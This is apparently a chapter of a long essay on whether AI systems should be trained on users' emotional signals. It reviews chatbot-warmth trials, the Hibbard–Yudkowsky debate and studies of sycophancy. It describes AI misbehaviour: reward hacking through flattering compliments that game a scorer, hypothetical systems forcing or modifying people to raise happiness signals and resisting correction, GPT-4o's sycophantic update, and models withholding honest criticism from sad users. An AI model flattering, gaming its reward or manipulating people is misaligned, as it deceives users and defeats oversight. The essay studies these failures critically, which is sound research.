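People's feelings and their stated preferences didn't agree completely, though. The feed people said they wanted also made them slightly angrier, sadder and more anxious than the chronological feed did. Presumably some of them wanted to know about a war or a corrupt official, and the news upset them. A system that took anger as a sign that a user didn't want a tweet would have hidden some of the tweets its users had asked for.

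Relying on what people say they want also has drawbacks. The feed based on these stated preferences contained less partisan hostility than Twitter's, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. When the researchers used hostility only to break ties between tweets that a reader wanted equally, the feed contained much less hostility. Readers wanted its tweets just as much, and on average the tweets made them no angrier than those in the feed ordered by time. It may therefore be possible to follow a reader's wishes and also take into account something else, such as how tweets make her feel.

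People in the study reported their own feelings, rather than having them read from their faces, and did so in the same survey as their preferences. Someone who has just said a tweet made her happy may be more likely to say she wants others like it, so the two measures may agree less in ordinary use. The feed based on what people said they wanted drew on only about twenty tweets per person. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study did not follow them long enough to see whether they would still stand by their answers.

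### Deciding which measure is mistaken

None of these results shows that a system should ignore feelings, because when two measures disagree, either could be wrong. A defender of step 3 can say that the record of people's feelings is accurate in each case, and that the students misremembered the cold water, academics misjudge how they will cope without tenure, and people scroll out of habit.

He has a strong case for the cold water. The researchers call the choice of the long trial a mistake, and doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the tub. Kahneman and colleagues add that people always agree that duration matters when someone points it out. Both points rely on what the students would say if they knew the facts, which is their endorsed preference. The record of their feelings is the better guide here because the students wanted less pain and had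 no other reason to keep a hand in cold water.

People are less clearly mistaken whenever they care about more than the total amount of pleasure. Many would choose a holiday that starts badly and gets better over one that starts well and gets worse, even if both contained the same amount of pleasure. Calling that preference an error requires assuming that each moment counts equally whenever it comes, and that each part of an experience counts the same whatever surrounds it. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds philosophical problems with both assumptions. A person who cares about how the holiday ends may be describing what she values rather than being misled by her memory.

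An experiment could test whether people choose less pleasant options by mistake or because they value something else. Researchers would record people's feelings during an ordinary activity, ask them beforehand what they wanted and afterwards how it had been, and note what they chose next time. They would then show each person all the records and ask which option they would take again. If people usually changed their minds to match the record of their feelings, the defender would have good evidence that forecasts and memories were at fault. If they accepted that the record was accurate and still chose the less pleasant option, it would be hard to maintain that they preferred the other one. The result would probably vary with the activity. People might defer to the record when choosing hold music but ignore it when choosing careers, where few students thought it a mistake to choose against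 their own happiness.

Someone who defends inferring preferences from emotional reactions might refuse to treat people's considered answers as decisive, but they would then be making a claim about what is good for people rather than what people prefer.

### The student's records

Suppose an assistant's harsh comments on a student's essay make her feel bad, at −4 per minute, for ten minutes, and then she closes the window. If the assistant had continued for five more minutes about her commas, she would have been mildly bored, at −1 per minute. The session's total would have fallen from −40 to −45, so by that measure the assistant was right to stop. But the average of the worst and final moments would have risen from −4 to −2.5, so if the assistant wants her to remember the session kindly, it should have continued. Neither figure measures whether the extra five minutes would have improved her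 essay, which depends on how much work her commas needed.

The peak-and-end pattern may also explain why she went to the gentler assistant the next day. The session ended at its worst point, so she may have remembered the ten minutes of hurt as worse than they were. Or she may have made a forecasting error, expecting more criticism to spoil her whole evening when the hurt would have passed by dinner. In both cases, a record of her feelings would count in favour of the harsh comments because it would show how briefly they hurt.

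Someone could find out which of her preferences was mistaken by showing her the records after the exam: her request, ten bad minutes, her return to the gentler assistant, and her mark. If she says she had forgotten how quickly she got over the comments and wishes she had gone back for more, then returning to the gentler assistant was the mistake. If she says she couldn't face the essay for two days and should never have asked, then the request was the mistake. She might also say that the comments felt exactly as bad as the record shows and that she would ask for them again. In that case, the record is accurate and she wasn't choosing by how she would feel.

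## What a month of warm or cold chatbots did to liking, attachment and wellbeing

The student may have gone back to the gentler assistant for a reason other than a faulty memory or forecast. People can feel drawn back to something without enjoying it more than before. If this happens with chatbots, a user's nightly visits are poor evidence that she enjoys them, and measuring her enjoyment might not reveal her growing attachment.

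### Liking without wanting

In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Berridge (2018) recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he believed it too, until he and his colleagues tested it by watching rats' faces. Rats, much like babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so an observer can score how much a rat likes a taste.

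*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the key experiment, in which researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the reward-related parts of rats' brains. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still showed the usual signs of liking a sweet solution when researchers put it into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system with an electrode made other rats eager to eat, but they showed no extra enjoyment of the food.

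Human studies show similar results. Drugs that block dopamine reduce how much people say they want more of a food or drug, but not how much they say they like it. Some newer drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and Berridge reports that 15% or more of patients who take them develop compulsions, such as gambling or shopping, apparently without enjoying these activities more. In a cocaine study that Robinson and Berridge cite, users could press one button for a very weak dose and another for salt water. They said both buttons delivered only salt water, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often, showing a chosen preference for cocaine without an experienced or reported one.

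When the student says she wants a better essay, her desire rests on what she expects it to do for her. Wanting that depends on dopamine is instead an often brief pull that a reminder of the reward can trigger. The two kinds of wanting usually go together, but an addict can feel the pull of a drug while sincerely wishing to quit. Robinson and Berridge think that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use strengthens the pull even if the pleasure stays the same or fades. Edmund Rolls separates the pull from the pleasure less sharply. His *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* proposes that the brain specifies each reward once, as a goal, which accounts for both the effort to get it and the emotion on receiving it.

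Supporters of Cowen's programme could point to the rats, whose faces still showed that they liked sugar when their behaviour no longer did. But the rats had no reason to fake a reaction out of politeness, as people sometimes do, and the researchers knew exactly what the rats were reacting to.

### Five versions of one chatbot

Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the paper on socioaffective alignment, wanted to know whether liking a warm chatbot and wanting to use it diverge when people talk to it for weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two trials with British adults between April and June 2025, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a further survey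 about a month later.

Each participant used one of five versions of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold to warm. Llama represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, that makes its replies warmer when added to those numbers and colder when subtracted. They added all or half of the vector for the two warm versions, subtracted all or half of it for the two cold versions, and left it out for the middle version.

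The warm versions joked, claimed to have emotions and experiences, confided in the user and took an interest in the relationship. The cold ones were formal and avoided all this. Written instructions could have produced similar differences, but in tests of that method, asking the chatbot to "act more like a tool" could change its manner. Steering mostly prevented this, so people kept the version they had been randomly assigned.

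The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy, with a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was. Every Friday they answered questions about attachment, including the researchers' main measure of wanting, which was how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

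The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. The figures are averages over the month, except for the intention to seek AI companionship, which was measured at the end.

| Measure | Warm minus cold (points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
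| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The version with half the steering vector did best on most of these measures, and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were warmer. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama with 0.28 of the vector added, so ordinary chatbots were already approaching the level people liked most.

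### How the appeal faded

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points in total, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 in total. So slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time.

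Ratings of helpfulness didn't follow this pattern. People who got tired of the warm chatbot's jokes and confidences didn't think its advice had got worse, and those who came to enjoy the cold chatbot had found it just as useful at the start.

These results matter for training because developers usually ask raters to compare replies in a single sitting, when warmth has its greatest advantage. In a one-day test, the warm chatbots' lead in how engaging people found them would have looked nearly three times as large as it was a month later. The warm versions also agreed with users more readily, so part of their early appeal may have come from flattery.

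### Sadness at parting

Meanwhile, people became sadder about the end of each week's conversations. Their sadness score rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with warmer versions. Their score for feeling understood fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, also faster with warmer versions. In a deepening friendship, one would expect people to feel better understood as they became more attached. Kirk and colleagues therefore interpret the results as wanting increasing without a matching increase in liking.

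That interpretation relies heavily on one question. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. They were also about to lose £12 an hour for taking part in a study that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. That might explain some of the increase, but it can't easily explain why people with warm versions were sadder than people with cold ones, since both groups were paid the same. Sadness at losing something, such as a good job, is also very different from the addictive pull that makes someone press a button for cocaine he can't feel.

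At the end, the researchers tested behaviour by telling participants that the servers would shut down and letting them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing, yet 44% did it. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had talked to the chatbot only once. However, people with warm versions were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version, some perhaps just out of politeness.

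People's stated intentions are better evidence that warmth itself had an effect. The warm versions left people 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship, after adjusting for their intentions at the start. A single warm conversation had no clear effect a month later. A month of use therefore seems to have changed what some people wanted, which is a problem for any system meant to satisfy preferences it also influences.

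Kirk and colleagues also estimated each participant's trends in liking and wanting the chatbot. They measured liking by ratings of how engaging and likeable it was, and wanting by sadness at parting from it.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45% | 14% |
| Liking fell | 23% | 18% |

The researchers describe the 23% of people whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. That figure covers users of all five versions, including the coldest, and counts any rise or fall, however slight. Wanting rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both. The actual figure is lower, so liking and wanting still tended to move together, though loosely.

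The comparison between versions is more informative than the total. About one more person fell into this group for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, a difference of roughly 4 percentage points. The difference was one more for every 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version were compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one. Discussing emotional topics with a warm version is closer to how people use companion apps.

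### Better moods, but no better month

Participants who discussed emotional topics also recorded their mood before and after each conversation. Allowing for their earlier mood, those with warm chatbots felt about 2.5 points more positive afterwards than those with cold ones. This benefit also shrank over the month.

Four weeks with a warm chatbot did not lead to better wellbeing than four weeks with a cold one. The researchers used standard questionnaires before and after the four weeks to measure depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. They then combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Warm and cold versions had the same effect on emotional health, to within 0.05 standard deviations. Social health was 0.04 standard deviations better with the warm versions, a difference that could easily be chance.

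Even a small effect might have been too much to expect, because ten minutes is about 1% of a waking day. A slightly better mood during those minutes could be real and still make no visible difference to someone's month. The null result is also reassuring about harm, at least at this level of use.

After a month, people who discussed their feelings had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Those who discussed policy also did better than people in the single-session trial, while those who discussed their feelings did about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may have spent time on emotional conversations that would have been better spent on other ones. But people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so the participants in each may have differed from the start.

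Giving the chatbot a memory did not change how engaging or likeable people found it, though they noticed that it remembered them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a five-day trial in which 992 people asked for relationship advice. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them.

### Other trials

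Kirk's participants had to talk to the chatbot for about the same time each day. In a four-week trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI let 981 people use ChatGPT as much as they liked beyond a daily minimum. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever group they were in.

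Participants who spent more time with the chatbot had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. The trial can't separate these explanations because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. The result is still useful to developers because time spent with a chatbot is often treated as a sign of satisfaction.

In a more recent experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break made people slightly less lonely, and the difference persisted two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Most participants had mainly used AI for work and other practical tasks, and some said they had asked other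 people for help instead during the break. A chatbot can therefore displace human company without being warm, and reading a user's mood during a chat could not reveal that they would otherwise have talked to a colleague.

Some studies have found benefits. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen student helped more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the two students had first met briefly in person.

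The most encouraging result comes from a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app built around an AI wellbeing coach called Sunnie. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that American college students assigned the app ended up with better emotional and general wellbeing than those who weren't. Sunnie's conversations lead into short exercises based on wellbeing research, whereas the steered Llama in Kirk's trial offered only conversation. Kirk and colleagues compared one chatbot with another, while the students without Flourish had no app, so some of the benefit may have come from expecting help.

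Whether any of this amounts to dependence is still disputed. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that people form bonds that matter to them, but concluded that the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

### What a longer record would have shown

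Over the month, the pleasure people took in the warm chatbots faded and their enjoyment of the cold versions grew. A system that tracked their feelings throughout would have detected both changes. It would also have found no advantage for warmth on the wellbeing questionnaires, which largely measure feelings over recent weeks. Critics of Cowen's view could say that the warm chatbots produced better feelings and stronger attachment without improving anyone's life, but the trial is stronger evidence against measuring feelings over short periods than against making feelings the target.

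It also supports Cowen's complaint about engagement. If people want a chatbot's company more while enjoying it less, a system that counts visits will treat attachment as satisfaction.

However, even a month may be too short to show which versions people would enjoy more in the long run. The warm versions' lead was shrinking, but they were still ahead on the last day, so a system that added up each session's ratings would have chosen warmth. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the cold versions would have been rated higher after about 31 sessions, and their total ratings would have caught up after about 62, or three months of weekdays. Trends like these usually level off, so the cold versions might never have caught up. In that case, a developer who cares only about enjoyment would have a reason to keep the chatbot moderately warm, whatever the effect on people's attachment.

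All of this assumes that the system can detect what people feel. Kirk's participants reported their reactions by moving sliders, and nobody checked whether their faces or voices showed the same feelings. A fall of 3 points in 100 over a month would be hard to detect from one user's expressions, because expressions match feelings only loosely. The participants were a cross-section of British adults, most of whom had not used AI for companionship in the past year. Someone lonely or unwell, who can talk to a chatbot for hours at night, might react very differently.

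An assistant that reads emotions might well detect that a user is sad when a conversation ends. Her sadness could mean that the conversation did her good, that she has nobody else to talk to, or that she has started to depend on the assistant. An assistant trained to prevent that sadness could do so just by keeping her talking.

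## What happens when a system is rewarded for making people feel good

An assistant may improve its score for sadness by keeping a user talking so that she is never sad to leave, and still harm her. So step 4 of the argument, that a system which raises emotional signals satisfies people's preferences, could be false even if the first three steps are true.

### How a good measure becomes a bad reward

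Suppose an assistant drafts many replies to a user's question, and software scores how pleased she would sound after each one. The score depends partly on how much the reply would benefit her and partly on everything else, such as her mood, a well-turned phrase or a mistake by the software. Call everything else error, so that

score = benefit + error

Suppose also that benefit and error are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since they vary equally, a high score is on average half benefit and half error, so a reply that scores 4 has an expected benefit of 2. The general formula is

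expected benefit = score × variance of benefit / (variance of benefit + variance of error)

If the error had a standard deviation of 3, its variance would be 9, and the same reply would have an expected benefit of only 0.4. In both cases, the reply with the highest score is the best choice. A developer who expects a benefit of 4 will get less than that on average, but picking higher-scoring replies helps the user.

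The calculation changes when training teaches the assistant to write high-scoring replies, because it can raise the score by increasing the error as well as the benefit. Suppose the same amount of training could make its replies either 1 point more beneficial or 3 points more flattering. Training on the score favours flattery, so the average score rises by 3 while the average benefit does not change. The benefit falls if flattering the user means leaving out a criticism she needs.

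A developer may get no warning of this. Suppose one draft in a thousand happens to contain a compliment that raises the score by 8 points without adding any benefit.

| Score | Drafts with this score that contain the compliment | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 0.0 |

The score works as the formula predicts among drafts that score 4, so a developer who tested it on them would be satisfied. A draft that scored 8 without the compliment would have an expected benefit of 4, but such drafts are so rare that almost every draft a thorough search finds with that score contains the compliment.

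### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

Researchers were arguing about this problem long before anyone could buy live emotion scores. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted machines far more intelligent than people to be safe. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed giving them an emotion, love for all humans, rather than governing them by laws, which are ambiguous and which a super-intelligent machine could search for loopholes. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned permanently into more intelligent machines as their reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. The more intelligent machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and their predictions would count as rewards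 too.

Hibbard warned against maximising a single number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He also suggested rewarding a machine when people wanted its company, so that it would try to attract them without forcing itself on them. That suggestion looks less safe after the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, in which people became sadder about parting from a chatbot even as the warm ones became less appealing.

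Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticized the proposal on a mailing list in May 2003. He argued that such a machine could meet its goal with a drug he called "euphoride", or with huge numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces. He said the machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that this described a crude reflex rather than intelligence. He argued that an intelligent machine would learn that people's long-term happiness depends on things like family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and that drug addiction makes them unhappy. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice and had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

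The example arguably helps Yudkowsky. Hibbard had no use for the tape recording because he cared about his wife, not only the sound. He needed to explain how a machine rewarded for the sound would come to care about her.

Yudkowsky returned to the proposal in a 2006 draft of a book chapter and asked whether the machine would end up covering the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He compared the machine to a neural network in a story that may not be true. In the story, Army researchers trained the network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it made no mistakes on photographs they had held back. It then failed the Pentagon's tests, because all the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise clouds.

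Hibbard (2006) replied in *Re: Two draft papers* that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a detector that recognised human expressions better than people do and would not mistake a molecular picture for a person. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the objection contradictory because it required the machine to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

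Yudkowsky (2006) replied in the same email thread that the mistake seems stupid only to someone who already knows what the designers wanted. "The AI *is* the code", he wrote, so it does not review the code and hand it back if the code does the wrong thing. While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody has a chance to teach it that they don't count. Once it can make them, an enormous number of tiny smiles outweighs its programmers' frowns. The compliment follows the same pattern, hardly appearing among drafts that score 4 but dominating those that score 8.

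### Would a capable system make that mistake?

Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Yudkowsky said friendliness, and tried to explain the difference in a message that Hibbard (2006) quotes in his third reply. He argued that any capable machine can tell a smiley face from a smiling woman, but may still classify both as "happy", because more than one way of generalising fits its training examples. Hibbard replied that people depend on agreeing with each other about such categories, and pointed to the fairly unanimous consensus that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He said a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to agree with them too.

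By then Hibbard had changed his design so that the happiness detector was no longer fixed in advance. One set of learning processes would keep updating the definition of happiness, with people's agreement as the reward, and another would learn how to act, with happiness as the reward. Hibbard (2006) also listed conditions for a fair test of his view. These included that the machine should count a dead person as maximally unhappy, give unhappiness more weight than happiness, and learn what makes each person happy in the long term. Yudkowsky compared these refinements to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. In *Magical Categories*, he argued that the new design only moved the problem, because the machine could now mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

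The same essay contains a stronger objection. Suppose Hibbard succeeded in making the machine count as smiles exactly the faces he would call smiling. A weak machine could get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could wire their faces into permanent smiles.

Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, eventually conceded something close to this. By then he had defined the reward as people's "long-term life satisfaction", and he acknowledged that a machine could earn more reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, but called it moot given what he regarded as the true error.

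Yudkowsky defended the smiley-face scenario again in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), saying that cognitive power alone doesn't prevent such an outcome. Deep learning has since strengthened Hibbard's case on one point. Networks trained on labelled examples have become very good at recognising faces, and a language model can readily explain why a drawing of a smile isn't a happy person. It now seems less likely that a detector would miss such an obvious difference.

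A detector that works on ordinary faces may still give a high score to a strange input that nobody would come across by accident, and a system rewarded for high scores is in effect searching for such inputs. This problem remains even if the finished system understands perfectly well what its designers meant, because its reward still comes from the detector.

### Misreading happiness and producing it badly

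The scenarios in this exchange fail for different reasons, which become clearer if we imagine flawless detectors.

| What the system does | Would a perfect smile detector reward it? | Would a perfect happiness detector reward it? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes molecular smiley faces | No | No |
| Wires people's faces into smiles | Yes | No |
| Gives people a drug that makes them happy | Yes, if they smile | Yes |
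| Changes people so that they are easily pleased | Yes, if they smile | Yes |

Better measurement would prevent the smiley faces and the wired smiles, so companies that improve their detectors are addressing those failures. It would not prevent the drug, because the happiness the drug produces is real. People object to the drug because they wanted to be happy about particular things, or because nobody asked whether they wanted it.

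Someone who accepts Cowen's definition of preference has trouble making that objection. If a person prefers whatever will make her happier, and the drug makes her happier for the rest of her life, then the system has given her what she prefers. He could reply that people need to consent, or that a system should serve the wishes they had before it changed them. Both replies are sensible, but both rely on something other than how she feels.

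David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, proposed that future systems learn from signals in the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, and use the user's satisfaction to help adjust which signals count. Silver suggested on a podcast that a system which understood people's "distress signals and their happiness signals" would change course as soon as it began to upset them, though he said he didn't claim to have the answers. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes him and replies that the system could score higher by forcing or modifying people to give more happiness signals. If the goal were fitness and the reward counted steps on a tracker, the system could attach the tracker to a paint shaker to record false steps. It could also get real steps by forcing the user to exercise on pain of death.

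The reply also applies to the adjustable part of the plan. Even if the user's feedback decided how much each of a hundred signals counted towards the reward, that would offer no protection if a capable system could exploit every reward that can be built from those signals. This argument concerns systems powerful enough to coerce people and resist correction. Flattery requires much less power, and experiments and products already provide evidence about it.

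### Training a chatbot on simulated feelings

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, came close to building what Cowen described, except that the users were simulations. The team, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, gave a large language model a character to play, with a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the chatbot, the simulator worked out how the reply would make this character feel, updated an emotion score between 0 and 100, and wrote the character's next message. Conversations lasted at most ten turns, and

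reward = final emotion score / 100

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 scenarios such as academic stress and quarrels. On a benchmark that also uses simulated users' final emotion scores, its average rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model and the best of those compared. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model lost only about a point on a mathematics test.

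As the score rose, the chatbot used much more praise and what the researchers call deep empathy, while advice and analysis of the user's problem remained rare. The researchers interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and describe advice as a low-effort shortcut that the reward discouraged. That may be right for someone who is grieving, but for the student with the vague thesis, praise would be the low-effort response. Deep empathy, as they define it, also includes telling the user a story from the supporter's own life, which a chatbot would have to make up.

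The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users by default in both training and testing. The chatbot may partly have learned what gets good reactions from DeepSeek-V3. It scored lower with simulated users who were more reserved and harder to please (59.6) and in everyday chat (62.1). The untrained model scored 37.8 in everyday chat, so some of the training's benefit carried over.

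Wang and colleagues call their rewards "verifiable" because the simulator derives each score through explicit reasoning steps. Anyone can check that the simulator gave a score of 80, but not whether a person would have felt that good. The team cites earlier evidence that the scores correlate with a standard questionnaire about relationships, and it checked that the chatbot wasn't just writing longer replies. But neither the reward nor the benchmark measured any human's feelings. The experiment therefore shows that training can raise a simulated user's emotion score, but not how talking to the trained chatbot would affect people.

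### Facebook's emoji reactions

Facebook had already rewarded emotional signals from real people, though to increase engagement rather than happiness. According to internal documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), from 2017 the software that ranked posts counted each emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") as five likes. Facebook reasoned that someone who takes the extra step of choosing an emoji has probably had a stronger emotional response. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the article for stressing anger when all five reactions got the same extra weight. The equal weighting makes the case more relevant here, because it means Facebook was rewarding emotional reactions in general.

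In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. "Haha" and "wow" were also more common on toxic posts and misinformation. These two are the nearest Facebook had to amusement and awe, so ignoring anger and rewarding only the feelings in Cowen's definition would not have removed the problem. (Some of the "haha" reactions were presumably mockery, in which case counting them as amusement was also a misreading.)

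Angry reactions were rare, at 429 million a week compared with 63 billion likes, according to a 2020 document. Even if each counted as five likes, they would have added only about 3% to the total, so their effect must have come from being concentrated on certain posts. People who wanted an audience could also learn which posts did well, and Facebook's researchers found that political figures were "weaponizing" the angry reaction. The people who post content can therefore make a ranking system's errors worse even if the software does not. Mark Zuckerberg had also encouraged a user to click "angry" to show dislike of a post, which would have led Facebook to show more posts like it.

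Facebook cut the weight of each of the five reactions to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set "angry" to zero and "love" and "sad" to two likes each. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. According to one document, users' activity on the site didn't change.

Cowen could fairly say that Facebook never tried his proposal, since a company trying to make users happy would not count their anger in a post's favour. Clicking an emoji is also a deliberate act, which may express approval, protest or solidarity even when the person doesn't feel much.

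### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings measure approval rather than emotion. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

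The company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. It believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It didn't report a test that isolated the ratings, so its account doesn't show how much of the flattery they caused.

OpenAI released the model after it did well on the company's standard tests and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It later said this was "the wrong call".

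Emotional signals might have caught some problems that thumbs-up ratings missed. A user whose anger a chatbot has just fuelled may give it a thumbs-up and still sound furious, and a system that listened to her voice could notice. But people usually enjoy flattery, so a flattered user's voice would be as misleading as her rating.

### Agreement that people like

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT‑4o, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the person posting had behaved badly, the models took that person's side 51% of the time.

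The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a single reply. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Roughly half of the replies and chatbots took the participant's side regardless of what had happened, and the rest were more critical.

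| | Imagined conflicts | Participants' own conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who got the sycophantic version with those who got the critical one. People also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the models more and were more inclined to use them again. A developer who optimized for those ratings or for return visits would get more sycophancy.

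Like OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, these ratings measure approval and trust. They don't show whether anyone felt happier, although people probably enjoy hearing that they were right. The experiments also didn't follow people for long enough to show whether their friendships suffered.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and human and others neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends, but agreement did. A chatbot can therefore be friendly without distorting people's judgement in this way, and a cold one can distort it just as much by agreeing with them.

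### Telling a model how the user feels

A developer might respond to the risk of rewarding good feelings, if there is one, by using emotional signals only as evidence, as the modest view recommends. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about that too. The researchers showed seven models the same posts in two ways, as an account by an unnamed narrator and as a message from the user. In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as someone who was a jerk to him in college, keeps quiet about it and pushes for a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when asked to assess the narrator, but its criticism was gentler when the juror was the user.

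The models often held back their criticism in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld its judgement from the user in 27.7% of the cases where it had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and Llama 3.3 did so in 46.3% of its own. The researchers then added a description of the user's recent mood, such as that she had been feeling sad lately. On average, the rate rose by another 12.9 percentage points when the user was described as lonely, 10.3 when distressed and 7.8 when joyful. When the subject was an opinion rather than a conflict, the models seldom switched to outright agreement. More often they stopped taking a position, which can look like tact or balance.

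Kindness may explain some of this, since a good friend also chooses when to criticize. But Li and colleagues measured whether the model implied that the user had done wrong, not how gently it did so. Joy also had an effect, which pity for the user can't explain.

The researchers supplied the moods in writing, so the study doesn't show how a model would respond to a real voice or face. It also doesn't show why the models behave this way, though training on human approval is an obvious possible cause. If it is the cause, adding an emotion detector to a model trained this way could make it less honest with unhappy people, even if no emotion score is ever part of its reward.

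### Rewarding feelings over a longer period

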